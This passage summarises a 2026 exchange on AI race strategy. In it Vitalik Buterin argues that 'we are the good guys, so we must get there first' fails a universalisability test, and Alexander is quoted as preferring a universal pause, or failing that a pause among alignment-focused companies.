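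In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Alexander's plan on different grounds. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. In his view, "we are the good guys, so we must get there first" fails this test, because an aggressive nationalist can say it as sincerely as a worried researcher. He also predicts that if several labs each believe they are the careful one, they will all speed up.

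*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that his first choice is a pause that everyone, including governments, agrees to. His second choice is a pause among the companies that take alignment most seriously, though he accepts that they might fail to arrange one.
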